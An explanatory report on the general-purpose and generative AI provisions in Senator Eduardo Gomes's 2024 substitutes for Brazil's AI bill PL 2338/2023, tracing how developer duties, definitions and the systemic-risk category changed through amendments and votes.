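# Generative and general-purpose AI in Eduardo Gomes's substitute for Brazil's AI bill

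## The bill, its rapporteur and the texts of 2024

PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill, number 2338 of 2023) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil, introduced by Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member assigned to report on it. During 2024 he wrote several complete substitutes for its text, with a new section of rules for general-purpose and generative AI. Over the year these rules grew to include duties on developers before release, a category of systemic risk and identifiers on synthetic content. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but it is not yet law. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).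 It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

### Where the bill came from

The text that Pacheco introduced was largely the work of a commission of jurists that he set up in 2022 to draft a single replacement for three earlier AI bills. Gomes (2024) recounts the commission's history in the report he put to his committee in June 2024. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters), chaired the commission, and Professor Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes was its rapporteur. It worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022, held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers, received 103 written submissions and produced a report of more than 900 pages that included a draft law.

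One of the three earlier bills, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber. It has ten articles and consists mostly of principles. Pacheco's bill has 45 articles in nine chapters and contains far more practical rules. It covers the rights of people affected by AI systems, categories of risk, governance inside companies, civil liability, codes of good practice, the reporting of serious incidents, and supervision with administrative sanctions.

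In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, to examine this and other AI bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it and Gomes was rapporteur. From February 2024 the committee had ten bills before it. Three of them dealt with uses of generative AI: the images and voices of dead people, manipulated faces and voices in advertising, and crimes against honour or of false identity. Gomes took up part of their subject matter. The advertising and criminal-law bills left the group on 26 June 2024 at the request of their author, Senator Chico Rodrigues, and proceeded separately.

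Gomes presents the rules on general-purpose and generative AI as an addition to the 2023 bill. His report lists what he kept from Pacheco's text and what he added, including a section on these systems under governance. His summary of the original's nine chapters mentions no such section. Gomes claims only that the dedicated section is new, so the 2023 bill may still have addressed such systems elsewhere. He also counts the rules on general-purpose systems among the innovations that bring the bill closer to international practice.

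### How the text changed during 2024

A rapporteur (*relator*) examines a bill for a committee or for the full Senate, recommends what to do with each amendment and drafts the text for the vote. A substitute (*substitutivo*) is an amendment that replaces an entire bill. Any senator can propose one. Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a substitute with 22 articles in November 2023, and Gomes used parts of it in his own.

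Once Gomes had read his report to the committee, he revised it through supplements (*complementações de voto*), each with a new consolidated substitute. There is therefore no single "Gomes substitute", and any account of what it requires needs a date. The main texts and votes are these:

- **24 April 2024:** preliminary text, ahead of any formal report.
- **7 June:** first report, with a substitute. Only six amendments were on the table.
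- **18 June:** new report, now dealing with 55 amendments. Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for time to study it.
- **4 July:** Gomes read a first supplement.
- **28 November:** Gomes read a second supplement.
- **3 December:** third supplement. The committee postponed the meeting at which it was to vote.
- **5 December:** a last supplement, and committee approval on the same day.
- **10 December:** approval by the full Senate.

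Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's passage, records the formal steps but has no entry for the preliminary text. Its only entries for 24 April are a committee meeting and two incoming documents, one from the federal audit court and one from a competition-law institute.

On 9 July, the day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests for delay, the committee postponed its consideration of the bill. It held one more hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, in September. The next new text came at the end of November, and the Senate voted twelve days after it was read.

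When Gomes read the November supplement, he counted 470 days since the committee began, one preliminary text, four reports, five extensions of the committee's term and 149 amendments, according to the verbatim record of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). His count of four reports matches the log if it includes the July and November supplements as well as the two June reports.

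Senators filed another 49 amendments before the committee voted, and Gomes's substitute then became amendment no. 199. Between the last two supplements, the list of amendments he accepted grew by only one, from Marcos Rogério. A further 45 amendments came in for the vote of the full Senate. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew fourteen of his, and Gomes, by then also rapporteur for the full Senate, recommended rejecting all the others. According to the Senado Federal log, the Senate adopted the substitute with one drafting adjustment, to article 44, so the text it passed was practically the same as the one that left the committee on 5 December. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta registered votes against it.

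### The definitions

The definitions below come from article 4 of the June substitute.

- **General-purpose AI system:** a system that runs on a model trained with large-scale databases, can perform a wide variety of distinct tasks and can serve different purposes, including purposes for which nobody specifically developed or trained it. It can also form part of other systems or applications.
- **Generative AI:** an AI model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code, with varying degrees of autonomy.

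The two categories overlap. A large chatbot would fit both. A tool that only produces synthetic voices would fit the definition of generative AI, but it could hardly be said to perform a wide variety of tasks.

Both definitions met resistance. Senators Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus each proposed deleting the definition of generative AI, arguing that it was broad enough to cover trivial automated decisions and would hinder everyday uses. Gomes refused, saying that the wording followed the OECD, UNESCO and President Biden's executive order on AI, and that a different definition would make the Brazilian law less compatible with other countries' laws.

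Senator Efraim Filho proposed an amendment to narrow the definition of general-purpose systems and regulate systems according to a threshold of computing power, measured in floating-point operations. Gomes rejected this too, because a law tied to a technical specification soon goes out of date. Efraim Filho withdrew the amendment on the day of the June report. As a result of Gomes's choice, the June text is vague, with no figure for how large "large-scale" is or how many tasks make a wide variety.

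The bill's duties fall on three kinds of "AI agent", by which it means people and organisations and not autonomous software:

- **Developer:** whoever develops an AI system, directly or by commissioning it, in order to put it on the market or use it in a service of their own, under their own name or brand.
- **Distributor:** whoever supplies an AI system for a third party to operate.
- **Deployer (*aplicador*):** whoever uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit. This includes configuring or maintaining it, or supplying data for its operation.

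All three can be individuals or organisations, public or private. A developer or distributor falls under the definition even if it charges nothing.

If a company builds a chatbot, a reseller supplies it to businesses and a bank sets it up to answer customers' questions, the company is the developer, the reseller the distributor and the bank the deployer. Their duties differ. In June, for example, Gomes relieved distributors of the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights. He reasoned that a distributor only passes a system on, while a developer designs it and a deployer can feed it data or reconfigure it.

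### Risk tiers and regulators

Most of the bill sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans systems in the top tier, excessive risk. The June text lists seven kinds of system in this tier, including social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and real-time biometric identification in public places, which is allowed in some cases for police and judicial purposes. The next tier, high risk, covers thirteen purposes, such as recruitment, access to education, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles on public roads. High-risk systems carry extra duties on documentation, testing and data. Systems outside both tiers must still meet general duties on transparency and security.

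The June text requires a system's developer and deployer to classify it through a preliminary assessment before it goes on the market or into use. A general-purpose system is harder to classify than a program that screens job applications, because it has no single purpose to look up in the list, so article 12 requires its developers to assess the uses they can reasonably expect. By 28 November Gomes had turned the preliminary assessment from an obligation into a good practice, with incentives for those who carry it out.

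A network of regulators, the SIA (*Sistema Nacional de Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial*), would supervise AI, with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. The ANPD would issue general guidance and supervise sectors that have no regulator of their own. It would not rank above the existing regulators, which would make the final decisions on technical matters in the markets they already supervise, including which uses count as high risk. In the Senado Federal transcript, Gomes explains that he wanted to avoid a central agency because it could add bureaucracy without protecting rights. He also concedes that the ANPD would need investment and perhaps a new administrative structure for this role.

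### Why generative AI, and how to regulate it

Gomes gives three reasons for concern about generative AI, which he describes here as the synthesis or manipulation of ultra-realistic audiovisual material. It can produce images or videos that defeat identity checks and so enable fraud. People can use it for crimes against honour, the Brazilian legal term for slander, defamation and insult, by altering recordings or making false ones that are almost impossible to tell from real footage. It can also affect elections by deceiving a large part of the population. The electoral court had already acted on this last concern ahead of the 2024 municipal elections, when it banned deepfakes from campaigning and required an explicit notice on electoral advertising made with AI.

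All three reasons concern fake pictures, video and sound, but the definition of generative AI also covers text and software code. They are good reasons for marking synthetic content, a measure Gomes adopted from an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso, but they do little to justify pre-release duties for developers of language models. The June report justifies the rules for general-purpose systems mainly by the wish to keep up with international practice.

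Gomes also kept criminal law out of the bill. He rejected two amendments on synthetic content that would have changed the penal code, one by increasing penalties for crimes against honour and the other by creating an offence of producing inauthentic content. He wrote that the bill dealt only with the civil side of the matter.

Gomes set out his general approach on 28 November. He told the committee that regulating too early can stifle innovation and regulating too late can allow irreparable harm. He called this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, whose own version focuses more on knowledge. In that version, nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is young, and by the time those effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. The federal audit court had warned Congress against excessive or premature regulation.

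Gomes put rights and general obligations in the law and left much of the detail to regulators, who can change it faster. In June he refused to remove the regulators' power to update the list of high-risk systems, because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. In November he rejected an amendment by Senator Nelsinho Trad on interactive AI systems, saying that specific rules could come later. Less than a week later, in the supplement of 3 December, he accepted the amendment in part.

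The other half of the approach was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. The risk tiers largely follow that principle. The section on general-purpose and generative AI follows it less closely, because it covers systems based on how their models were trained and what they can do, regardless of their use. Opponents of the bill's stricter parts used the same principle. Senator Izalci Lucas proposed deleting the entire list of high-risk systems, arguing that regulation should focus on applications of the technology. Gomes, whose list consists of applications, rejected the amendment.

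## Duties before release in the mid-2024 texts

Articles 32 to 34 of the 18 June 2024 text set out the duties of developers of general-purpose AI. Article 32 lists six requirements that a developer must meet before putting a general-purpose model on the market or into service. Article 33 requires developers who offer a model as an online service to cooperate with the companies that build on it. Article 34 allows the ANPD, the data protection authority, to simplify these duties.

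### What developers must do

Under article 32 of the text that Gomes presented, the developer must:

1. Show, through suitable tests and analyses, that it has identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and the democratic process.
2. Document the risks that it could not mitigate, along with environmental and social impacts.
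3. Use only lawfully collected and processed datasets, under proper data governance. The article refers to Brazil's data protection law and to the chapter of the bill that deals with copyright.
4. Design the system so that it can reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Ways of checking this include model evaluations, documented analysis and extensive testing during development.
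5. Follow applicable standards to cut energy use, resource use and waste, taking the context of use into account, and to make the system more efficient.
6. Write technical documentation and clear instructions, so that later developers and deployers understand how the system works.

If testing showed that a chatbot gave voters the wrong polling date, its developer would have to reduce the problem and then record whatever it could not fix. The bill defines information integrity as information that is on the whole accurate, consistent and reliable, so ordinary factual errors could count as risks to it, as well as deliberate disinformation.

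Interpretability usually means how well people can understand why a model gives a particular output, and corrigibility means how well they can correct its behaviour or stop it. The bill defines neither term and sets no minimum level for either. Researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model, so much would depend on what the ANPD accepted as "appropriate".

Under Article 32, developers judge for themselves whether they have met the requirements, and they do not need the ANPD's approval before release. They must keep technical documentation ready in case the authority asks for it. Article 25 separately requires developers to share with the authorities their preliminary assessments, in which they classify a system's risk themselves.

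### Which models and developers the duties cover

Article 32 applies to every general-purpose model, whatever its size, number of users or degree of risk. A university spin-off with a small language model would face the same six requirements as the largest AI companies.

The way a developer distributes a model makes no difference either. The article covers stand-alone models, models inside other products, online services and models under free and open-source licences. Article 1 also limits two possible ways out:

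- The law does not normally apply to purely private, non-commercial use, but this exemption does not extend to the section on general-purpose and generative AI.
- The government must create simplified regimes for systems with open and free formats, but high-risk systems and those covered by this section cannot benefit.

The government must also create simplified regimes for systems that serve "national development" (*fomento nacional*). This provision has no such exception, so a Brazilian general-purpose model might qualify.

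The six requirements do not apply to a generative model that is not general-purpose, such as a tool that only produces voices, but the rules on record-keeping and cooperation do. Gomes rejected Amendment No. 14, which would have extended the six requirements to generative AI.

The record-keeping rule requires developers to keep the technical documentation in items V and VI of article 32 available to the authority for ten years after release. Item VI covers documentation, but item V covers energy, and the record of remaining risks is in item II. The reference to item V looks like a drafting slip. Read literally, the rule leaves out the record of remaining risks, which is probably the most useful safety document.

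Article 33 applies to models that developers offer as a service, for example through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. For as long as the developer provides and supports the service, it must cooperate with others in the chain so that they can mitigate risks. If a company builds a medical assistant on such a model and finds that it gives dangerous dosages, the developer would have to work with the company to reduce the risk. Regulations would set exceptions, based partly on the risks in each area of use and on whether each company can handle them alone. A developer that only publishes a model for download does not appear to have this duty.

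Under article 34, the ANPD and the other regulators would decide when to simplify the duties, according to the risk and the state of the technology. The article does not mention waiving them, but sectoral regulators may relax or waive requirements for the general governance duties in article 17. The ANPD would also approve codes of conduct and self-regulation for general-purpose AI. Joining a code would be voluntary, but regulators would consider membership when applying penalties.

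In the June text, the section on general-purpose and generative AI would take effect 180 days after the law's publication, while most of the law would take effect after two years. The text is reprinted in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for a later committee hearing. The government would have two years to give the ANPD the resources it needed. For about eighteen months, developers could therefore have had duties that the ANPD was not yet equipped to check.

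### The April draft and the comments of May

The preliminary text of 24 April already had a section on these systems. The section's title also named foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many uses. By June Gomes had removed the word "foundation" from the title, although article 33 still refers to "foundation systems".

Organisations had about two weeks to comment. Idec (2024), a consumer association, wanted Gomes to delete an exemption in article 1 for AI with open and free formats. It argued that companies might choose open formats to escape liability, and that open systems can cause the same harms as proprietary ones, including bias, deepfakes and misuse of personal data. By 18 June he had replaced the exemption with the simplified regime described above, so the law would apply to open systems, with lighter duties.

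The change mattered less for general-purpose models because the April exemption already excluded them, along with generative and high-risk systems. A deepfake tool would normally count as generative AI, so Idec's example of deepfakes is weaker than its other points.

In its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, counted more than 20 obligations even for systems below high risk. It asked Gomes to drop fixed risk grades and let each sector set them from evidence, with reviews at predictable intervals. It also worried that heavy rules would hurt competition, because large companies can spread the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups, which may then be encouraged to sell themselves to bigger rivals. ITS Rio made this argument about high-risk systems, but it applies just as well to article 32, which has no size threshold.

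Gomes kept the risk grades but partly adopted another ITS Rio suggestion, on research. The April text exempted testing, development and research only if the system did not go on the market. ITS Rio proposed exempting systems on the market too, as long as their purpose remained exclusively scientific. The June text includes the condition about scientific purpose, in almost the same words, but keeps the reference to systems that are not on the market. The awkward wording makes it hard to tell whether the exemption became wider or narrower.

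### What changed between the June and July texts

The first June report contained a stricter version of article 32 that required developers to involve independent experts and set up a quality-management system (Gomes, 2024). The table compares this version with the text of 18 June and with the changes Gomes listed in his July supplement, where article 32 became article 30.

| Rule | First June report | 18 June | July supplement |
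|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to test for | Also includes the spread of disinformation and of speech promoting hatred or violence | Both removed | No change listed |
| Independent experts | Involved in risk testing and model evaluation | Removed | No change listed |
| Quality-management system | Required | Removed | No change listed |
| Instructions written for | Later developers | Later developers and deployers | Everyone in the chain, including distributors |
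| Documentation kept for | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Grounds for exceptions to cooperation | Include economic and operational feasibility | Feasibility removed | No change listed |

Most of the cuts came between the two June reports. The most important cut removed the independent experts, leaving developers to test their own models without an outside check before release. Removing disinformation from the list had less effect, since developers still had to test for risks to the integrity of information. The new list does not mention hate speech, though some hate speech could still count as a risk to fundamental rights.

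Amendment 38, from Senator Izalci Lucas, is the likely source of these cuts. It aimed to ensure market interoperability and promote Brazilian innovation in generative and general-purpose AI. It targeted the opening of article 32, its items I, IV and VII, and both its paragraphs. Items I and IV contained the references to independent experts, and item VII contained the quality-management system. Gomes accepted the amendment. The cuts would save developers money, but it is hard to see how they would help different systems work together, which is what interoperability normally means. The rule on open-source models, in the first of the two paragraphs, survived unchanged.

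The content of accepted amendments did not always appear in the text. In amendment 15, on the instructions for later developers, Senator Alessandro Vieira wanted these developers to meet all legal duties on AI governance, not just those in one chapter. Gomes recorded the amendment as accepted, but the new wording mentions no duties for later developers and says only that they should understand how the system works.

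Some changes favoured developers, but removing economic feasibility from article 33 made it harder for them to avoid cooperating on grounds of cost. However, regulators could still add their own criteria.

### Amendments on the scope of the rules

Other senators wanted to change which systems the rules covered, and here Gomes gave way much less.

Amendments 21 and 26, both rejected, would have deleted the definition of generative AI and left articles 32 and 33 referring to a term the bill did not define. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso thought the text did not deal with generative AI sufficiently, and in amendment 36 he proposed two separate articles on it. Gomes rejected the amendment without giving a reason.

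In amendment 37, Izalci Lucas proposed limiting the whole law to high-risk systems. Duties would then have applied to a general-purpose model only if it counted as high risk. Gomes rejected this too, again without giving a reason. The amendment would have removed many protections that have nothing to do with general-purpose AI, but it did point to a real tension between article 32 and Gomes's own reasoning. Elsewhere in the same report he writes that the weight of regulation should be proportional to a system's risk, yet article 32 does not distinguish by risk.

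Senator Efraim Filho's amendment 41 proposed a threshold of computing power, which Gomes's report gives as 10 "floating points per second". This must be an error, probably a lost exponent, because any modern phone performs billions of such operations per second. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations and President Biden's executive order used 10^26, but both figures measure the total computation used to train a model, not its speed. Gomes's report does not make clear which number Efraim Filho intended.

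Gomes objects that technical figures go out of date. This is a good reason not to write a number into the law, but the law could still have set the principle of a threshold and left the ANPD to choose and update the figure. Article 34 does this only in part, since the duties apply to everyone until the ANPD simplifies them.

Gomes also rejected amendment 55, from Senator Fabiano Contarato, which was meant to ensure that the law covered companies that train their models as non-profits and later become for-profit. The amendment may have been unnecessary, because the definition of a developer already includes organisations that charge nothing.

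### The July supplement and the postponed vote

By 4 July senators had filed another 74 amendments. Gomes identified only two of them as proposals to change the requirements for developers of general-purpose AI: no. 58, from Senator Carlos Viana, and no. 89, from Senator Laércio Oliveira. He rejected both together with a group of amendments on impact assessments, and his stated reasons concern only the assessments.

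His changes to the duties were small. The main ones were extending the instructions to distributors and cutting the period for keeping documentation from ten years to five, the same period the June text set for keeping preliminary assessments. He changed the timetable more significantly. The section on general-purpose and generative AI would still take effect after 180 days, but the article on penalties would not apply until two years after publication, to give companies time to adapt. Developers would therefore have had duties for about eighteen months before the ANPD could fine them under this law.

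Viana, who chaired the committee, planned to hold the vote on 9 July. Pacheco wanted the full Senate to vote in the week of 15 July. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, thought this was too fast. On 18 June he had asked for hearings on five themes, with guests including the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The committee held three hearings between 1 and 3 July. On 4 July, according to the Senado Federal transcript, Pontes said the work was going well but asked for more time for ideas to settle.

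Senator Esperidião Amin, who was not a member of the committee, came to the same meeting worried that the bill covered matters that belonged in other laws. Gomes tried to reassure him that this was not the bill on fake news, the electoral code or a reform of the regulatory agencies. Viana complained of last-minute questions and of press reports that did not match the committee's work.

Gomes was more annoyed by parties who negotiated a point, got what they wanted and immediately started bargaining again. He was willing to keep talking and make more changes, but he wanted the committee to move forward on what it had already agreed. Otherwise, he said, "it is not negotiation, it is stalling, it is a boycott". In his view, an agreement leaves each side partly satisfied and partly unhappy.

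He did not name the people he meant, but he singled out CNI, whose concern he described as development, and largely agreed with it. He said Brazil was turning its factories into assemblers of foreign parts because it had no proper policy to promote its own industry. He also warned that stopping the bill for one sector would hold back the others, including health and finance.

The senators who spoke before Gomes read out his supplement did not raise the duties in article 32, and Pontes had not listed general-purpose models among the topics for his hearings. The arguments on 4 July were mostly about the pace of the work, the scope of the bill and industrial policy, so it would be wrong to assume that the pre-release duties caused the delay.

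Marcos Rogério, who filed the requests for delay on 9 July, had reason to want more time. The July supplement attributes eleven amendments to him, and Gomes had accepted one of them, on protecting trade secrets.

Industry had another opportunity to put its case at the committee's hearing on 4 September. According to the Senado Federal agenda, the guests included a lawyer from CNI and a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington. Ronaldo Lemos, a director of ITS Rio, was also on the list, but Idec was not.

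## The December 2024 text and the limit to systemic risk

On 28 November 2024 Gomes limited the pre-release duties, which had covered every general-purpose model, to general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk". That category first appears in his supplement of the same day, the *Complementação de Voto*, where he describes it as a filter for specific and additional obligations. It remained in the bill that the full Senate approved on 10 December.

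The rules are in articles 29 to 33 of Gomes's next supplement, the *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December. He deleted article 31 two days later.

### What counts as systemic risk

Article 4 defines systemic risk as the potential negative effects of a "general-purpose and generative" AI system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Batista (2025) quoted the same wording in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, a July 2025 presentation on the bill in the Chamber of Deputies.

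The bill defines systemic risk loosely. "Systemic" usually suggests harm that spreads through a whole system, as in a banking crisis, but the definition does not require the harm to spread or the model to be large or widely used. The bill also gives no measure of a "significant" impact.

It is also unclear whether a system must be both general-purpose and generative, or only one. Gomes probably meant that either is enough, because he says he accepted an amendment to add generative systems to the general-purpose ones. The drafting does not fit this reading very well, since the first duty in article 30 is to describe the "general-purpose" model.

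The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Brazilian text has no such threshold, so a small model could qualify, but developers would find it much harder to tell in advance whether theirs does.

### Who decides

Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to make a preliminary assessment of the expected levels of risk, including any potential systemic risk.

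This is an exception to the general rule in article 12, since article 29 requires developers of generative and general-purpose AI to assess their systems, while other developers and deployers "may" do so. A summary of the approved bill, Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, is therefore right that the assessment is compulsory for generative AI. It is also compulsory for general-purpose AI. When Gomes presented the change to the committee, he left out the exception and said only that the assessment was no longer compulsory, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

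Article 29 gives developers little help in recognising systemic risk. It tells them to consider the uses they can reasonably expect and the criteria for high risk, for which it cites the wrong section. These criteria include whether harm is reversible and whether a system affects vulnerable groups. Another is a high potential for "systemic" harm, for example to cybersecurity, but the bill does not connect this criterion to its definition of systemic risk.

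Under article 12 of the November text, the ANPD and the sectoral regulators may ask to see an assessment or require one. The ANPD may also change a developer's classification of a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. The article does not mention systemic risk by name, so a developer could dispute whether the power to reclassify extends to it.

Only developers of high-risk systems have to share their assessments without being asked. A developer that finds no systemic risk in its chatbot could therefore release it without telling any regulator, and the ANPD would have to find out about it on its own.

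### The duties in article 30

If a system has systemic risk, its developer must do the following before making it available or putting it on the market for commercial purposes:

1. Describe the general-purpose model.
2. Document the tests and analyses carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible.
3. Document the risks that it cannot mitigate.
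4. Use only lawful, properly governed data.
5. Publish a summary of the training data, as regulations will specify.
6. Follow standards for saving energy and resources.
7. Write technical documentation and instructions for everyone in the chain.

The description and the summary of training data are new. Most of the other duties come from the June text, but the one on risk is much weaker. The June text required developers to show that they had mitigated risks to a list of protected interests, including fundamental rights. The December text requires them to document their tests instead, and it drops the list. A developer could record a serious risk that it was unable to fix and still release the model without breaching article 30.

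Gomes also dropped the requirement to design systems for appropriate levels of interpretability, corrigibility and cybersecurity, and this section of the bill no longer sets a period for keeping documents. All AI agents still have a general duty under article 17 to keep their systems secure and respect people's rights, but regulations would have to define what that involves.

The words "for commercial purposes" may create another gap, because a university that publishes a model for research might not be covered. A company that releases a free model to attract customers probably would be, since the bill's definition of putting a system on the market includes giving it away.

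As in June, the way a developer distributes a system makes no difference, so article 30 also covers open-source models with systemic risk. Developers can use codes of good practice to show that they comply.

Two other articles apply with or without systemic risk. Article 32 requires developers to cooperate with companies that build services on their systems, for example through an API. Article 33 lets the ANPD, together with the other regulators, decide when to simplify or waive the duties in this section. Under the June text, it could only simplify them.

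### The changes read on 5 December

Gomes read the committee his last supplement on 5 December, and the committee approved it at the same meeting without a recorded vote. The transcript is Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Some of the changes he read were already in his text of 3 December.

In June Gomes had rejected Amendment 14, Senator Alessandro Vieira's proposal to extend the duties to generative AI. He now listed it among the accepted amendments that he had previously failed to record as accepted. The text of 28 November already included generative systems in article 30, so he was bringing the record into line with the text. The amendment achieved less than it would have in June, because article 30 now covered only systems with systemic risk.

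Amendments 163 and 164, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, and 184 and 198, by Senators Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira, sought to limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected all four, saying that the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk. This is true of article 30, but articles 29 and 32 have no such limit.

The senators' limit would also have covered different models. High risk depends mainly on use, so a small model that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, while a very capable model with no listed use might not. Systemic risk depends on a model's potential effect on rights, regardless of the use its developer intends.

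Article 31 applied to every developer of generative AI, whether or not the AI posed systemic risk. Before a commercial release, developers had to take measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Regulators could ask for evidence of these measures in formal proceedings.

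Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the article in amendment 153. Gomes kept it on 3 December, defending information integrity as a concept the UN, UNESCO and the G20 had already discussed at length. On 5 December he deleted it, arguing that freedom of expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that the bill could never be used to affect it.

This reason required removing only the reference to information integrity, but Gomes also removed the duties on fundamental rights and the environment. The section therefore lost its only rule requiring developers of ordinary generative systems to mitigate risks before release.

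For the same reason, he removed risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list. He kept serious violations of information integrity among the incidents that companies must report, and rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 154, which would have taken them out.

In article 32, Gomes added that developers must cooperate "to the extent of their participation". He said he did this to clarify each agent's responsibility. The wording would help a developer whose model plays only a small part in someone else's product, but the bill gives no way to measure participation.

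### Industry, civil society and free speech

Marcos Rogério made the fullest case against information integrity at the meeting, asking who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate and warning of a "ministry of truth". Senator Humberto Costa had defended the concept earlier, arguing that the bill concerned those who produce AI, not fake news or the people who spread it. He said that someone who asks a system for an article should be able to count on accurate information.

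Costa's argument fits article 31 better, since the article placed duties on developers rather than on people who post content and listed freedom of expression among the things to protect. But Marcos Rogério's concern about vagueness had merit, because regulators could have demanded evidence of measures to protect information integrity without any agreed standard for judging those measures.

Senator Randolfe Rodrigues said he would reopen the debate on amendment 153 in the full Senate, but this did not lead to a separate vote. According to the Senado Federal log, all requests for separate votes on individual amendments were withdrawn on 10 December, so article 31 stayed out of the text.

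On 5 December Gomes thanked several organisations for supporting his work and the published text. They included Febraban (the banks' federation), Fiesp (the São Paulo industry federation), the culture and broadcasting sectors and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. He said that CNI (the national industry confederation) had indicated convergence with the text and made recommendations, but his statement does not show that CNI agreed with every article.

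The software association ABES said that the bill regulated technology and not its use, yet it wanted general-purpose models kept in scope. These positions are difficult to reconcile, because rules for general-purpose models have to apply before anyone knows all of the models' uses. Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research organisation, backed the text but also named setbacks.

It would be easy to put all the cuts down to industry pressure, but the Senate's records support a more limited conclusion:

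- **Article 31:** Gomes attributes the deletion to concerns about free speech, and the amendment came from a senator who made that argument in person.
- **Assessments:** Gomes says he relaxed the rules on preliminary and impact assessments to respect and encourage economic freedom. He links the voluntary preliminary assessment to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that dealt mainly with healthcare.
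- **Recommendation systems:** On 3 December he took internet platforms' large-scale recommendation systems off the high-risk list. He gave both reasons, saying that the wording was too general and could harm important sectors, and that the bill must not affect free speech.
- **Systemic risk:** He names no company, association or senator as the source of the limit.

In his November supplement, Gomes includes the limit in a series of changes that he calls more favourable to innovation. He also says that the text moves away from Europe's precautionary approach, and cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The limit helped developers and came less than three months after a hearing at which industry representatives spoke, which makes industry influence plausible but does not prove it.

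### Example: an open-weight chatbot

Suppose a developer publishes a general-purpose chatbot model whose weights anyone can download under a free licence. The developer does not intend it for any high-risk use, and the preliminary assessment finds no systemic risk. The table compares the developer's duties under the 18 June and December texts.

| Duty | 18 June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Required | Required |
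| Test for and mitigate foreseeable risks | Required | Not required by this section |
| Document remaining risks | Required | Not required by this section |
| Lawful data and data governance | Required | No duty under article 30, but other data protection and copyright rules apply |
| Design for interpretability, corrigibility and cybersecurity | Required | General duty of security only |
| Reduce energy use and waste | Required | Not required by this section |
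| Technical documentation and instructions | Required, and kept for 10 years | Relevant documentation on development only |
| Cooperate with companies that build on the model | Only if offered as a service | Only if offered as a service, and to the extent of its participation |

The developer would keep one main duty from this section, the preliminary assessment. It would also have to report serious incidents and take measures to prevent banned uses, such as producing child sexual abuse material. The separate rules on marking synthetic content do not depend on systemic risk.

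Open-weight developers may also gain from a change in article 1. The November text no longer excludes general-purpose and generative AI from the simplified regimes for open and free formats. It excludes only high-risk systems. Regulators would decide whether downloadable weights count as an "open format".

If a company adapts the model into a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients, it becomes a developer under article 18, because it has changed the system's purpose. It would also have to meet the high-risk rules if the tool posed a relevant risk to patients' health. Three amendments would have excluded a simple change of purpose from article 18, but Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

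If the original developer's assessment found systemic risk, all seven duties in article 30 would apply before a commercial release, despite the free licence.

### Penalties

The Câmara dos Deputados lists the penalties as a warning, a fine, suspension and a ban on processing data. For a company, a fine can reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, capped at R$50 million per infringement.

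In the example, the developer could face a penalty for skipping the preliminary assessment, but not for failing to document its tests under article 30, because that duty would not apply to it. If the developer made the assessment but got it wrong, the ANPD could try to reclassify the model, but articles 29 and 30 contain no rule on whether the developer would be liable for the period before reclassification.

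Gomes refused several amendments that would have prevented regulators from combining penalties for the same conduct.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

On 17 March 2025, the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber, where a special committee took it up with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. In a presentation in July, Batista proposed adding three concepts to the definitions in article 4.

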